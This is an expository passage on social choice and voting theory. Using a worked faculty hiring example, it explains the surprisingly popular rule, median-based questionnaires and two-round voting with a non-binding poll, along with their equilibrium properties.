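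With three or more possible answers, several can be more popular than people predicted, and then the simple rule doesn't pick a single answer. Prelec and colleagues have a more complex formula for that case, which adjusts each answer's votes according to how the supporters of different answers predict one another.

### What goes wrong when voters care about the result

A department member who favours a candidate has a stake in the result, unlike someone answering the question about Philadelphia. The member can help the candidate by claiming a favourable impression and predicting that nobody else had one, which raises the count and lowers the number it has to beat. Prelec and colleagues warn of such dishonestly low predictions and suggest discouraging them with the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring system that pays respondents for accurate predictions and surprisingly popular answers. A department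 can hardly pay its members for their votes, so Schoenebeck and Tao look for a procedure in which voters' only incentive is the choice of winner.

The damage from exaggeration depends on the balance between the camps. With 25 friendly members predicting 0 per cent and 30 unfriendly ones predicting 100, the exaggerations nearly cancel out, and the averaging rule still works. If five friendly members become unfriendly, making the camps 20 and 35, the average prediction rises to about 59 per cent. A good candidate then gets only 56 per cent favourable reports on average and is rejected about 84 per cent of the time, although 66 of the 101 members would want to hire the candidate if they knew the candidate was good.

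### The median voter theorem

Taking the average gives voters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose five people must agree on a budget, and they prefer 10, 20, 40, 60 and 90. The average is 44, and the person who wants 90 can raise it to 66 by asking for 200. The median is 40, and it stays at 40 if that person asks for 200. They can move the median only by asking for less than 40, which would lower it.

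The median also has majority support. Voters have *single-peaked* preferences if each has a favourite point on a line and likes other points less the further they lie from it on either side. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with such preferences, the median voter's favourite beats any other point in a majority vote. In the budget example, the three people who want 40 or less prefer 40 to any higher figure, and the three who want 40 or more prefer it to any lower one. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Black with this result and with showing that nobody gains by misstating their favourite point. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, argued that this resistance to strategy justifies the median's central role. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that the majority result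 does not carry over to candidates who differ in more than one dimension.

Members can be placed on a line by the cut-off they prefer, even though the choice itself is only between A and R. Friendly members want A to win however few favourable reports there are, so they prefer a cut-off of 0 per cent. Unfriendly members prefer 100 per cent. Contingent members want a cut-off that separates good candidates from poor ones, and in a large group any cut-off between the share of favourable reports expected in L and the share expected in H does this.

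If the organiser takes the median of these 101 numbers, A wins exactly when at least 51 of them are below the share of favourable reports. This gives the same result as if everyone had learned the share and voted according to their own cut-off.

### The ballot

Schoenebeck and Tao call their procedure the Wisdom-of-the-Crowd-Voting Mechanism. The ballot they suggest for a faculty vote has two questions, which read as follows with slight abridgement:

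1. Choose one answer.
   - (a) I definitely want to accept this candidate, regardless of what my colleagues think.
   - (b) I definitely want to reject this candidate, regardless of what my colleagues think.
   - (c) Having talked to the candidate, I am more inclined to accept than before.
   - (d) Having talked to the candidate, I am more inclined to reject than before.
2. If you chose (c) or (d), what percentage of the faculty do you believe will choose (a) or (c)?

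Friendly members should choose (a) and unfriendly ones (b). Contingent members report their impression with (c) or (d) and then make a prediction. The organiser proceeds as follows:

1. Count every (a) and (c) as a favourable report, and every (b) and (d) as an unfavourable one.
2. Enter a prediction of 0 per cent for everyone who chose (a) and 100 per cent for everyone who chose (b). Keep the predictions of the contingent members as they are.
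3. Put all the predictions in order and take the median.
4. If more than half of the members chose (a), A wins. If more than half chose (b), R wins.
5. Otherwise, A wins if the share of favourable reports is greater than the median prediction, and R wins if not.

The fourth step is included for clarity, since the fifth would give the same result without it. If most members chose (a), the median is 0 and the share of favourable reports must exceed it. If most chose (b), the median is 100 per cent, which the share cannot exceed.

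The phrase "more inclined than before" is there so that contingent members report what they learned from the interview rather than what they would now decide. In Schoenebeck and Tao's example, a member thinks the candidate has a 10 per cent chance of being good and raises this to 30 per cent after a favourable interview. This member would still reject the candidate if deciding alone, but should tick (c). If the ballot asked for a verdict instead, the votes could fail to reflect what members learned from the interviews when the CV is this weak, just as they do under sincere voting when the CV is strong.

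The contingent members do not have to work out what a tied vote would reveal or how often to vote against their impression. Schoenebeck and Tao compare this to the *revelation principle*, under which a procedure can ask people for their information and then carry out for them the strategy they would otherwise have had to find. A textbook application would require members to report everything they know, including the prior and the signal probabilities, but here a single percentage is enough.

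### The department's result

A contingent member with a favourable impression expects all 25 friendly members and 73.3 per cent of the 46 contingent members to report favourably. That makes 25 + 46 × 0.733 = 58.7 favourable reports, or 58 per cent of the department. A contingent member with an unfavourable impression expects 56.5 favourable reports, or 56 per cent.

In ascending order, the predictions are 25 zeros, then the 56s, then the 58s, then 30 hundreds. The median is the 51st prediction, which is 58 per cent unless at least 26 contingent members had an unfavourable impression. In that case A would have at most 45 favourable reports and would lose whether the median was 56 or 58 per cent. A therefore needs 59 favourable reports, so at least 34 of the 46 contingent members must have had a favourable impression.

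| | Good candidate (H) | Poor candidate (L) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected favourable reports | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Favourable reports needed for A | 59 | 59 |
| Probability of the right decision | 89% | 96% |

The questionnaire's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.886 + 0.4 × 0.965, or about 0.92, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary majority ballot and 0.94 for the ideal quota of 58. It is two percentage points less accurate than the ideal quota because its cut-off is one report too high. Honest predictions always fall between the two expected counts, but not necessarily at the best point. This matters less in larger groups, where the expected counts are more votes apart. In a department of 1,010 with the same proportions, the accuracy would be above 99.9 per cent.

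With 101 members, the exact wording of the second question matters. The calculation follows Schoenebeck and Tao's formula, which applies the same predicted share to all 46 contingent members, including the one making the prediction. But members know their own answers, and someone who ticked (c) and took this into account would predict exactly 59 reports out of 101. A would then need 60, and the accuracy would drop to 0.88. Asking about the *other* 100 members avoids this, because the prediction is then 58 per cent and the cut-off returns to 59.

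The cut-off adjusts to the membership without any action by the organiser. If the camps were 20 and 35, contingent members would predict about 53.7 reports, A would need 54, and the accuracy would still be 0.92. The average prediction failed badly in that department, and a quota left at 58 would also do poorly, rejecting 59 per cent of good candidates.

Unlike a quota of 58, the questionnaire does not override a majority. If 55 members are friendly and 46 unfriendly, A wins. If 44 are unfriendly and 57 contingent, A needs only 42 favourable reports, and the unfriendly members cannot block every candidate. Because 42 is well under half of the reports, such a win may need explaining.

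Some bodies require more than a simple majority, as many countries do for constitutional amendments. Schoenebeck and Tao adapt the procedure to such rules by replacing the median with a prediction further up the order. Under a two-thirds rule, the department would use the 68th of the 101 predictions. That is still a contingent member's prediction, so good candidates could be hired as before, with 71 informed members in favour. Under a three-quarters rule, the department would use the 76th prediction, which is 100 per cent. R would then always win, as it should, because 71 supporters are too few.

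### Why honest answers are an equilibrium

Schoenebeck and Tao prove that honest answers form an approximate strong equilibrium. They judge incentives by what members expect before the state is known, since that is when people vote, and they judge the result by what members would want once they know the state. The main argument is easiest to follow in a very large group, where honest answers lead to the right decision with certainty.

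If one camp has a majority, honest answers already give its members what they want, and the other voters cannot prevent this. If neither camp has a majority, any group that wants to profit from lying must change the result in at least one state.

As under an accurate majority vote, contingent members will not join, because they already get the decision they want in both states.

Friendly and unfriendly members cannot both profit either. If they knew the state, this would be obvious, since one camp wants A and the other R. Before they know it, they might consider a trade in which poor candidates get in more often and good ones less often. Whether both sides could gain depends on how much they care in each state. Schoenebeck and Tao assume that all members, even friendly and unfriendly ones, like A better in H than in L and R better in L than in H. In one of their examples, a friendly member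 prefers A to R by 3 points if the candidate is good and by 1 point if the candidate is poor. An unfriendly member prefers R to A by 1 point if the candidate is good and by 3 if the candidate is poor.

If the trade adds a wrong acceptance with probability x and a wrong rejection with probability y, the friendly member gains x and loses 3y, so the trade benefits that member only if x is more than three times y. The unfriendly member gains y and loses 3x, so that member benefits only if y is more than three times x. These two conditions cannot both hold.

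The argument depends heavily on this step, because the two camps together have 55 of the department's 101 members and could set the median wherever they liked. The step would fail if friendly members mainly wanted weak allies and unfriendly members mainly feared strong rivals. The 3s and 1s would then be swapped, and both camps would gain from a trade in which x and y are equal.

That leaves each camp on its own. The friendly members want as many favourable reports as possible and as low a median as possible. If they answer honestly, the procedure already counts each of them as a favourable report with a prediction of 0, so no other answer could help them more. The same argument applies in reverse to unfriendly members. Choosing (a) or (b) honestly is therefore a *dominant strategy* for predetermined members, meaning it is at least as good as any other answer whatever the rest of the department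 does.

In a finite group, honest answers occasionally lead to the wrong decision, so the proof needs two cases. If some members lie together and the probability of error stays very small, the outcome has hardly changed and nobody gains much. If their lies make errors clearly more likely, the contingent members are worse off and will not take part, and the argument about the two camps applies with small adjustments. The probability of error and the tolerance ε both shrink exponentially as the group grows, but the bound is too weak to be useful at 101 members.

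In the department, honesty is close to an equilibrium but not exactly one, because contingent members can gain slightly by misreporting. With a cut-off of 59, a contingent member's report is decisive when 33 of the other 45 contingent members reported favourably. Even with an unfavourable impression, a member in that position should give H a probability of 0.71 and would prefer A. A member who always ticked (c) would raise the accuracy by about half a percentage point, compared with more than two points from always voting R on the ordinary ballot. All 46 contingent members could do better still by agreeing to predict 57 per cent, which would lower the cut-off to 58 and raise the accuracy to 0.94.

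The advantage over simple majority is that members can reach a good equilibrium by answering honestly, without randomising or dividing up roles.

The proof assumes that contingent members can compute their predictions. Schoenebeck and Tao think the result would still hold if real predictions were roughly equal to the two ideal values or fell between them. That is reasonable, but it excludes a shortcut that did no harm under the averaging rule, where members predict only for the state they think more likely. Contingent members with a favourable impression would then predict 61.8 reports, the expected number for a good candidate, and the median would usually be one of their predictions. A would need 62 reports, and good candidates would get the job only 56 per cent of the time. A larger group would not help much, because the count in H would still land above or below its average about equally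 often. The median protects the result from exaggerated predictions but, unlike the averaging rule, does not protect it from this shortcut.

### Using everyone's own prediction

Schoenebeck and Tao also describe a variant in which all 101 members answer the second question and the organiser leaves every prediction unchanged. Friendly and unfriendly members have interviewed the candidate too, so if they are honest they also predict 58 or 56 per cent. The median is again normally 58, and accuracy is still about 0.92. This version needs the separate check for a majority of (a) or (b) answers. With 55 friendly and 46 unfriendly members, everyone would predict exactly 55 favourable reports, the count would equal the median, and A would lose without the check.

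The variant is easier to explain and treats all predictions alike, whereas members may distrust a procedure that converts their predictions to 0 or 100. But under the variant, honesty is no longer a dominant strategy for the two camps, because a friendly member does best by predicting 0 and an unfriendly one by predicting 100.

A camp with less than half of the members can gain only a limited amount by exaggerating, because it cannot push the median beyond the honest predictions of the others. In the department, if the 25 friendly members predicted 0 and everyone else was honest, the median for a poor candidate would often drop from 58 to 56 per cent, raising the candidate's chance of being hired from about 3.5 to about 8 per cent. If the unfriendly members responded by predicting 100, the predictions would be the same as in the original version. The original therefore seems better for a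 group that expects exaggeration, since it gives both camps the benefit of exaggerating even if they don't think of it.

### Asking for a personal cut-off

In a third version, contingent members directly state the percentage of favourable reports above which they would want to accept, instead of making a prediction. Friendly members again count as 0 and unfriendly ones as 100, and the median determines the outcome. Schoenebeck and Tao regard the two questions as mathematically equivalent when there are two states, but leave open which would work better in practice.

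The personal cut-off and the median prediction are equivalent in a very large group, but in the department the cut-off does slightly better. Contingent members who know that a good candidate can expect 61.8 reports and a poor one 52.6 might choose the midpoint, 57.2. A then needs 58 reports, which is the ideal quota, and the accuracy is 0.94. The shortcut that damages the median prediction is also less of a danger here, because the question makes members think about both kinds of candidate.

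With more than two states, the personal cut-off becomes necessary. Suppose candidates can be poor, adequate or excellent, with prior probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and make a favourable impression on 20, 60 and 80 per cent of members on average. All members want to hire only an excellent candidate, so the cut-off should lie between 60 and 80 per cent. But a prediction is an average over all three states, and the high probability that the candidate is poor pulls it down. Members predict 58 per cent after a favourable impression and 33 per cent after an unfavourable one. An adequate candidate impresses about 60 per cent of them, more than anyone predicted, so a large department would hire that candidate by mistake. If members instead name a personal cut-off, such as 70 per cent, the department rejects an adequate candidate and hires an excellent one.

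When members also disagree about how good a candidate has to be, Schoenebeck and Tao redefine the types by comparison with the majority. A member is friendly if, at some quality level, they would accept a candidate whom most of their colleagues would reject, and unfriendly if they would reject one whom most would accept. Contingent members have the same threshold as the majority. With these definitions, neither the friendly nor the unfriendly members can form a majority, and largely the same proof shows that honest answers form a strong equilibrium in the limit.

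The last question on their sample ballot for this case wrongly asks contingent members to predict the fraction of favourable reports, although they show that predictions can fail with more than two states. An organiser who adopts this ballot should ask for the personal cut-off instead.

More than two signals are easy to handle. If members rate the interview from one to ten, the organiser can fix a dividing line in advance and ask only whether each member's impression was above or below it. Schoenebeck and Tao leave open the case of more than two alternatives, which is much harder. A median requires options that can be ordered on a line, the surprisingly popular rule loses its simple form, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every non-dictatorial voting rule with three or more possible winners can be manipulated unless preferences are restricted.

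### Does the ballot require infinitely many bits?

Han and colleagues object to the precision that the questionnaire requires because they treat each prediction as a probability distribution, which would take infinitely many bits to write down. But when reports can only be favourable or unfavourable, a single percentage specifies the whole distribution, and the ballot requires only that percentage. The version with a personal cut-off also needs only one percentage, however many states there are.

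That percentage does not need many digits either. The count of favourable reports in the department has only 102 possible values, from 0 to 101, so a member could state the prediction as a number of colleagues in seven bits. Rounding can move a cut-off by a vote or so in a small group, but here 58 per cent gives the same cut-off of 59 as the exact 58.15. The difficulty for voters is working out a sensible prediction.

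## Holding a public poll before the binding vote

On the questionnaire, contingent members have to name a percentage before they know how their colleagues answered. Two-round voting lets them see the count first. In *The Art of Two-Round Voting*, Han and colleagues set out the procedure in five steps:

1. Every member receives a signal, which in the department comes from the interview.
2. Everyone votes A or R in a poll that decides nothing.
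3. The organiser announces how many votes A received, without names.
4. Everyone votes A or R again.
5. A wins if it gets more than half of the votes in this second round. Otherwise R wins.

The recommended strategies are "informative, then sincere". Friendly members vote A in both rounds and unfriendly members vote R in both. Contingent members vote on their impressions in the poll, then use the published total to judge whether the candidate is more likely good or poor, and vote accordingly in the binding vote. Nobody randomises, and members of the same type follow the same strategy. In the department, no strategy with both properties worked on a single majority ballot.

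### From the poll result to the second vote

Suppose A receives x votes in the poll. Contingent members know that 25 of these came from friendly colleagues, so k = x − 25 of the 46 contingent members had a favourable impression. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the candidate is good are

(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.8 / 0.6)ᵏ × (0.2 / 0.4)⁴⁶⁻ᵏ.

Each additional vote for A means one more favourable impression and one fewer unfavourable one, which multiplies the odds that the candidate is good by 4/3 × 2, or 8/3. The probability therefore rises steeply, from 0.11 at 55 votes to 0.48 at 57, 0.71 at 58 and 0.95 at 60. Members don't need to add their own impressions, because the total already includes their poll votes.

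Setting the odds equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives the general formula for the cut-off, where F is the number of friendly members and C the number of contingent ones:

x* = F + [ln(P(L) / P(H)) + C × ln(P(l in L) / P(l in H))] / ln[(P(h in H) × P(l in L)) / (P(l in H) × P(h in L))].

For the department this is

x* = 25 + [ln(2/3) + 46 × ln 2] / ln(8/3) ≈ 57.1.

Contingent members therefore vote for A in the binding vote if it got at least 58 votes in the poll. A wins the binding vote 71 to 30 if they vote for it and loses 25 to 76 if they don't. The accuracy is 0.94, the same as with a quota of 58 on a single ballot, because A wins in the same cases. But the binding vote is an ordinary majority vote, so it can't override a majority as the quota of 58 could.

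The alternative that leads in the poll can easily lose the binding vote. A poor candidate can expect about 53 poll votes, and about two thirds of poor candidates would win a majority in the poll and then lose heavily. *Informational roles of pre-election polls* finds that this can also happen in a different model, where some voters are uncertain about the state and everyone answers the poll truthfully.

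Han and colleagues illustrate the formula with 20 voters, of whom five are friendly, six unfriendly and nine contingent, using the department's prior and signal probabilities. The cut-off is about 10.95, so contingent voters back A if it gets at least 11 poll votes. Because 11 is also a simple majority of 20, A would win in the same cases if the same people followed their signals on a single ballot, and the accuracy would be about 0.76 either way. The poll starts to matter in larger groups, where the cut-off moves away from half the votes. With 200 voters in the same proportions, it is about 113.2, well above the 101 needed for a majority.

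### How exact the cut-off has to be

Few people would work out 57.1 in their heads, and they don't have to. In the poll, a good candidate can expect 61.8 votes and a poor one 52.6. In a large group, the actual total is almost always close to one of the two expected values, so any cut-off that stays clear of both tells the states apart. At the department's size the choice matters more, but it still leaves some room:

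| Poll votes from which contingent members back A | A wins in H | R wins in L | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | >99% | 60% | 0.84 |
| 56 | 99% | 81% | 0.91 |
| 57 | 97% | 88% | 0.93 |
| 58 | 94% | 93% | 0.94 |
| 59 | 89% | 96% | 0.92 |
| 61 | 69% | 99% | 0.81 |

One natural cut-off comes from the surprisingly popular rule. Before the poll, members expect A to receive

25 + 46 × (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 58.1 votes.

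If members back A whenever it does better in the poll than they expected, A needs 59 poll votes and the accuracy is 0.92. To follow this rule, members only have to compare the poll result with what they expected.

Bayes' rule always puts the sincere cut-off between the two expected totals once the group is large enough. If exactly 60 per cent of contingent members had a favourable impression, as expected for a poor candidate, each impression would on average contribute

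0.6 × ln(4/3) + 0.4 × ln(1/2) ≈ −0.10

to the logarithm of the odds, which favours L. If 80 per cent had one, the average contribution would be about +0.09, which favours H. The evidence balances in between, at the 71 per cent from Laslier and Weibull's formula. The prior adds a fixed amount that doesn't grow with the group.

For the same reason, members can disagree about how bad each mistake is. If hiring a poor candidate is r times as bad as losing a good one, the cut-off rises by ln r / ln(8/3). A member who considers it three times as bad has a cut-off of 58.2 instead of 57.1, and one who considers it ten times as bad has 59.4. These differences stay the same as the group grows, while the gap between the two expected totals widens in proportion to the group's size.

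When cut-offs differ, A needs votes from 26 of the 46 contingent members in addition to its 25 friendly votes, so the 26th-lowest cut-off among the contingent members decides the result. If friendly members count as zeros, this is the 51st-lowest of all 101 cut-offs, which is the median the organiser would use if members wrote their cut-offs on the questionnaire. Two-round voting therefore gives the same result as the questionnaire with personal cut-offs, provided members would use the same cut-offs in both. A few wildly wrong cut-offs do little harm in either procedure. With the poll, everyone has to vote twice, but members don't have to name a number. Someone who sees a total of 65 can tell that the candidate did well without knowing whether their exact cut-off is 57 or 59.

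### Why friendly and unfriendly members distort the poll

The poll would be more useful if all 101 members voted according to their impressions. Contingent members could then back A if it received at least 71 poll votes, and accuracy would be close to 0.99. But friendly members would have a strong reason to cheat. If all 25 of them voted A in the poll regardless of their impressions and nobody else adjusted, they would raise a poor candidate's chance of being hired from about 2 per cent to about half. Unfriendly members would have the same reason to vote R.

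Contingent members can't prevent this, but they can allow for it if they know that 25 votes for A and 30 for R are automatic. They can subtract those votes and read the other 46 as honest reports. The group still loses the impressions of 55 people, as it does under the quota of 58.

Once colleagues make this correction, friendly members would hurt a good candidate's chances by voting honestly in the poll. If all 25 voted on their impressions while contingent members still waited for 58 votes, a good candidate would get 56.8 votes on average and be hired only 43 per cent of the time. Friendly members want the candidate hired, so they have good reason to vote as their colleagues expect.

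Accuracy alone does not make a set of strategies stable in two-round voting. On a single ballot where both camps vote as they wish, accuracy close to 1 is enough for an approximate strong equilibrium. Han and colleagues point out that with a poll, the camps can help contingent voters reach the right decision by answering the poll honestly, but each camp would rather exaggerate.

### What Han and colleagues prove

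All the theorems concern growing groups in which the proportions of the three types stay fixed and neither camp has a majority. Han and colleagues prove that the accuracy of "informative, then sincere" voting approaches 1, and that this voting is an approximate strong equilibrium whose tolerance ε shrinks to zero. The same holds for any other cut-offs that differ from both expected totals by a fixed share of the group's size.

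The accuracy argument uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent random votes is likely to stray from its average. The probability that the poll total is on the wrong side of the cut-off falls exponentially with the size of the group. When the total is on the correct side, all contingent members vote for the correct alternative, which wins because the opposing camp has less than half of the votes.

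The incentive argument closely follows Schoenebeck and Tao's proof for the questionnaire, which reduces the problem to deviations by a single camp. A camp cannot gain by deviating alone, because its members already do all they can for their preferred outcome in both rounds. A friendly member who voted R in the poll would only make contingent members less likely to vote for A. When every outcome is worth 0 or 1, the proof gives a tolerance of six times the probability of error. For the department that is about 0.38, so the bound is weak for a group this size.

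A further theorem also covers strategies that aren't natural. In two-round voting, *every* sequence of approximate strong equilibria with a vanishing tolerance has accuracy approaching 1 as the group grows. Han and colleagues show that if accuracy stayed clearly below 1 however large the group became, some coalition could make a gain that doesn't vanish.

If the two camps vote for their favourites in the binding round, the coalition consists of the contingent members. They can switch to voting on their impressions in the poll and then use a cut-off halfway between the expected totals in the binding round. The only obstacle is that the camps might vote oddly in the poll. If all 55 predetermined members polled against their impressions, they would contribute an expected 11 votes for A if the candidate was good and 22 if the candidate was poor. Adding the contingent members' votes would give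 expected totals of 47.8 and 49.6, which are almost impossible to tell apart. The contingent members can solve this by polling against their impressions too. The expected totals are then 20.2 for a good candidate and 40.4 for a poor one, so they back A if the total is low.

If the camps do not vote for their favourites in the binding round, contingent members may need another camp's votes to change the result. Suppose all 101 members vote A in both rounds. The 46 contingent members can't change the result alone, but the 30 unfriendly members would join them, because correct decisions would produce R 40 per cent of the time instead of never. In general, correcting wrong acceptances helps the unfriendly camp and correcting wrong rejections helps the friendly one, so at least one camp gains from a move to near-perfect accuracy. That camp and the contingent members together have a majority. When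 members value outcomes on a finer scale, this step needs the assumption, which Schoenebeck and Tao also make, that friendly members care more about the result in H and unfriendly members care more in L.

The remaining theorem is that a poll never removes a good equilibrium of the single ballot. If members have a single-ballot arrangement that is an approximate strong equilibrium and lets both camps vote as they wish, they can ignore the poll, use the arrangement in the binding round, and still have an approximate strong equilibrium. Because nobody reacts to the poll, the accuracy is unchanged and neither the friendly nor the unfriendly camp can gain by changing its poll votes. For example, a very large department that had already settled on a fixed group of contingent members who always vote R could keep that arrangement. Han and colleagues conclude that two-round voting is more powerful,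 because it can reach the informed majority decision whenever a single ballot can and also has simple equilibria where the single ballot has none.

### What may happen between the rounds

These theorems are based on what members expect from a plan before they receive their signals. But members of a real department would learn the poll result and could then change their minds. Game theorists usually model such situations as *extensive-form games*, in which each player's plan must also make sense at every later stage. Han and colleagues did not analyse two-round voting this way. They explain that the usual solution concepts for such games, subgame perfect and perfect Bayesian equilibrium, cover only deviations by individuals, and that no suitable version for groups exists yet.

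The natural strategies pass the individual test if contingent members consider both mistakes equally bad. After the poll, these members all hold the same belief about the candidate and want the same result, so none has a reason to vote for the alternative that is less likely to be right. In the poll, they face the same choice as on a single ballot with a quota of 58, so an honest vote is best there as well. Friendly and unfriendly members can't do better than vote for their favourites.

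If voters reasoned individually, bad equilibria would also be possible again, such as everyone planning to vote A in the binding round whatever the poll shows. The theorem excludes this plan only because a coalition could replace it.

Some of these coalitions would have to rely on promises. Suppose the department's 25 friendly members agree to report their impressions honestly in the poll, and the contingent members agree to back A if A gets at least 50 poll votes, instead of 58. The poll now contains 71 honest reports. Accuracy rises from 0.94 to 0.97, and A's overall chance of winning rises from 59.0 to 60.7 per cent, so both groups gain. But if the friendly members broke their promise and all voted for A in the poll, a poor candidate's chance of being hired would rise from under 5 to about 82 per cent. The contingent members would be unwise to rely on the agreement unless they could check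 that it was kept, and they can't do that if the poll is anonymous.

The definition of an approximate strong equilibrium does not account for this problem, since it allows every joint plan. The stability result for the natural strategies is therefore stricter than necessary, because it covers even coalitions whose members would abandon the plan. The result that all equilibria are accurate becomes weaker, because its proof uses joint plans to rule out bad strategies. This probably matters little in practice. The proof needs a camp's cooperation only when predetermined members vote against their own wishes in the binding round, which they have little reason to do. Otherwise the coalition consists of contingent members, who have no reason to deceive one another if they value the outcomes alike.

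### What the poll doesn't tell members

The organiser of a two-round vote needs to know only how to count, but the contingent members need more information to interpret the poll total. They must know how many colleagues are friendly and how often good and poor candidates each make a favourable impression.

A poll total of 58 could come from 25 friendly members and 33 favourable impressions, which suggests a good candidate, or from 31 and 27, which suggests a poor one. If the department had 31 friendly members but everyone believed it had 25, a poor candidate would be hired about 63 per cent of the time. The poll can't correct this mistake because it reports only the total.

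Han and colleagues assume that the prior, the signal probabilities and the shares of the types are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. They note that strategic voters with no information about the prior may fail to reach the informed majority decision. It is an open question whether voters could reach that decision with vaguer knowledge, and whether one or more rounds of polling could help them form a common belief.

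Members also need to know who took part. *Repeat Voting* (2022), a proposal for holding elections twice, warns that fewer people may turn out for the first round because they will have another chance to vote, and that those with strong or extreme positions are more likely to turn out. Suppose that all 25 friendly and all 30 unfriendly members of the department vote in the poll, but only half of the contingent members do. A good candidate can then expect about 43 votes, and colleagues who wait for 58 will reject everyone. If they know exactly who stayed away, they can lower the cut-off to 41, but with only 23 honest reports the accuracy drops to 0.86. A department can avoid the problem by taking the poll in the room just before the vote. The problem is harder to solve in a public election. *Repeat Voting* suggests averaging each candidate's percentages from the two rounds to encourage participation,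 but the first round would then no longer be just a poll, and the theorems would not apply.

In the model of Han and colleagues, every member also gets an impression of fixed quality without effort. *Elections with Opinion Polls* (Gomberg and Hoshino, 2024) instead studies voters who all want the correct choice but need effort to learn about the alternatives and the polls. Polls again make the correct choice more likely, but its probability does not depend on the size of the electorate, so it doesn't approach 1 as more people vote. The model of Han and colleagues fits a department where everyone has to interview the candidate anyway better than it fits a national referendum.

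### Straw polls and deliberation

Much of the earlier research on non-binding polls had discouraging results. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* added a straw poll to the jury model, and the result depended on how similar the jurors' preferences were. Jurors have a reason to lie in the poll if they would disagree about the verdict after some of its possible results.

*Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) gives an example with four jurors, each of whom has a private signal that is right three times in four. Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. Two jurors would convict if guilt is more than 40 per cent likely, and the other two only if it is more than 60 per cent likely. If all four signals were public, the jurors would agree when one or three signals pointed to guilt, but disagree when two did, because guilt would then be 50 per cent likely.

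Suppose these jurors hold an honest straw poll and conviction takes three votes. They will then convict only if the poll shows at least three signals of guilt. A juror with the lower standard who has received a signal of innocence can change the verdict by reporting guilt only when exactly two of the others report guilt. This juror wants a conviction in that case, and so lies. If two votes were enough to convict, the incentive to lie would shift to jurors with the higher standard, who would have a similar reason to hide a signal of guilt.

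Other studies find that honest talk is fragile when preferences differ:

- *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (2007) finds that truthful equilibria exist only if participants of every preference type are optimistic that their own type is in the majority. In the department no type can believe this, because everyone knows that each has fewer than 51 members.
- Austen-Smith and Feddersen argue in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006) that members will share everything only if they are uncertain about one another's preferences.
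- Burke and Taylor (2008), in *What's in a poll?*, consider pre-election polls about which candidate people prefer. Truthful answers can be an equilibrium in a small electorate where voting costs almost nothing, but not in a large one or where voting is costly, because respondents then try to influence how others vote.
- Odora, in *Deliberation and Voting*, studies elections in which one candidate is correct in some states while voters disagree in others. Truthful communication is never an equilibrium in a large enough electorate, whatever the voting rule.

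These results are consistent with the theorems about two-round voting, which don't assume that everyone is honest. Friendly and unfriendly members lie whenever their impression conflicts with their wishes, and the procedure works because they do so predictably. Thordal-Le Quement and Yokeeswaran, in *Subgroup deliberation and voting*, find a similar equilibrium in juries that must be unanimous to convict. Jurors who require strong evidence report honestly in the straw poll, while those who convict more readily always report guilt. Everyone then ignores the uninformative reports and votes based on the honest ones.

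They also find that such juries can do better if each type confers separately before the vote, at least when jurors use simple strategies. In the department, a private meeting of the 46 contingent members would produce the same information as the poll. But members would first have to declare their types, which the poll doesn't require, and a friendly member could pose as contingent to get into the meeting.

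Coughlan's problem returns when contingent members differ in how they weigh the mistakes. Suppose one member considers hiring a poor candidate ten times as bad as losing a good one, and everyone else will back A if it gets at least 58 poll votes. This member's poll vote matters only if exactly 57 others have voted A. Even with a favourable impression, the member would then think the candidate good with probability 0.71, but hiring would require at least 0.91. The member should therefore lie and vote R in the poll. This lie changes the outcome in only about 4 per cent of votes in the department, and less often in a larger one. Han and colleagues can treat it as negligible because they ask only for an approximate equilibrium, but it is not negligible in a committee of four.

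Gerardi and Yariv allow any form of communication before the vote. They prove that all voting rules except the two unanimity rules then have the same set of equilibrium outcomes, and that one round of public messages is enough to reach any of them. In the proof, members agree on a decision while talking and then all vote for it. Unless the rule requires unanimity, no single vote can change a unanimous result, so nobody has a reason to vote differently. This holds whether the rule requires a simple majority or three quarters of the votes.

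This argument requires the department's 30 unfriendly members to vote A whenever the discussion favours the candidate. They would be unlikely to do so, because voting A can never help them and might hurt them. Gerardi and Yariv discuss this objection using a jury of 12 with no private information, in which nine members want an acquittal and three want a conviction. If all of them vote for what they want, the defendant is convicted when a conviction requires three votes and acquitted when it requires four, however long they talk. Without such self-defeating votes, the equivalence holds only under conditions that exclude "blind partisans". Lawyers try to do roughly the same when they question potential jurors before a trial.

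A limited version of the equivalence holds in the department even with partisans. After the poll, A gets either 71 votes or 25, so any quota from 26 to 71 in the binding round gives the same result as a simple majority. No candidate would reach a quota of 72.

Equivalence between rules also does not guarantee that the outcomes they share are good. In *Deliberation and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen stress that the theorem does not ensure that members reveal their private information in the debate. Members could exchange uninformative messages and do equally badly under every rule.

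Having a vote after the poll also matters. Han and colleagues contrast their model with one in which voters only answer the poll and a single policymaker then decides. In a large poll of this kind, full honesty is again not an equilibrium. The policymaker can still learn the truth if moderates answer honestly and the policymaker allows for exaggeration by extremists, but this requires the policymaker's views to be close enough to those of the people polled. Under two-round voting, the members make the decision themselves, so the result doesn't depend on a policymaker's preferences.

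### Voting in turn

A department could save a round by holding a roll call, in which members vote one after another, but hearing the earlier votes need not help later voters. *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* (Dekel and Piccione, 2000) shows that if identical voters share a strategy that uses their signals and is an equilibrium when they vote simultaneously, it remains an equilibrium when they vote in any order. The result extends to groups that, like the department, also contain known partisans.

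A vote matters only if the others split evenly. Suppose the first 40 members have voted 30 to 10 for A, which is evidence in the candidate's favour. The next member's vote will matter only if the other 60 then vote 20 to 40, which is equally strong evidence against the candidate. Whatever the early votes were, the total in that case is 50 to 50, and the equilibrium strategy already makes the best choice for it. So the department could keep its randomised strategy, with an accuracy of 0.875, and the order of voting would change nothing.

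Voting order can still matter despite the theorem. Knowing who voted for A is useful if some members are better judges than others. Dekel and Piccione also find that sequential voting can beat simultaneous voting if members use unusual strategies, in which a better signal sometimes makes a member less likely to vote for A. Such strategies would be even harder to coordinate than a division of roles.

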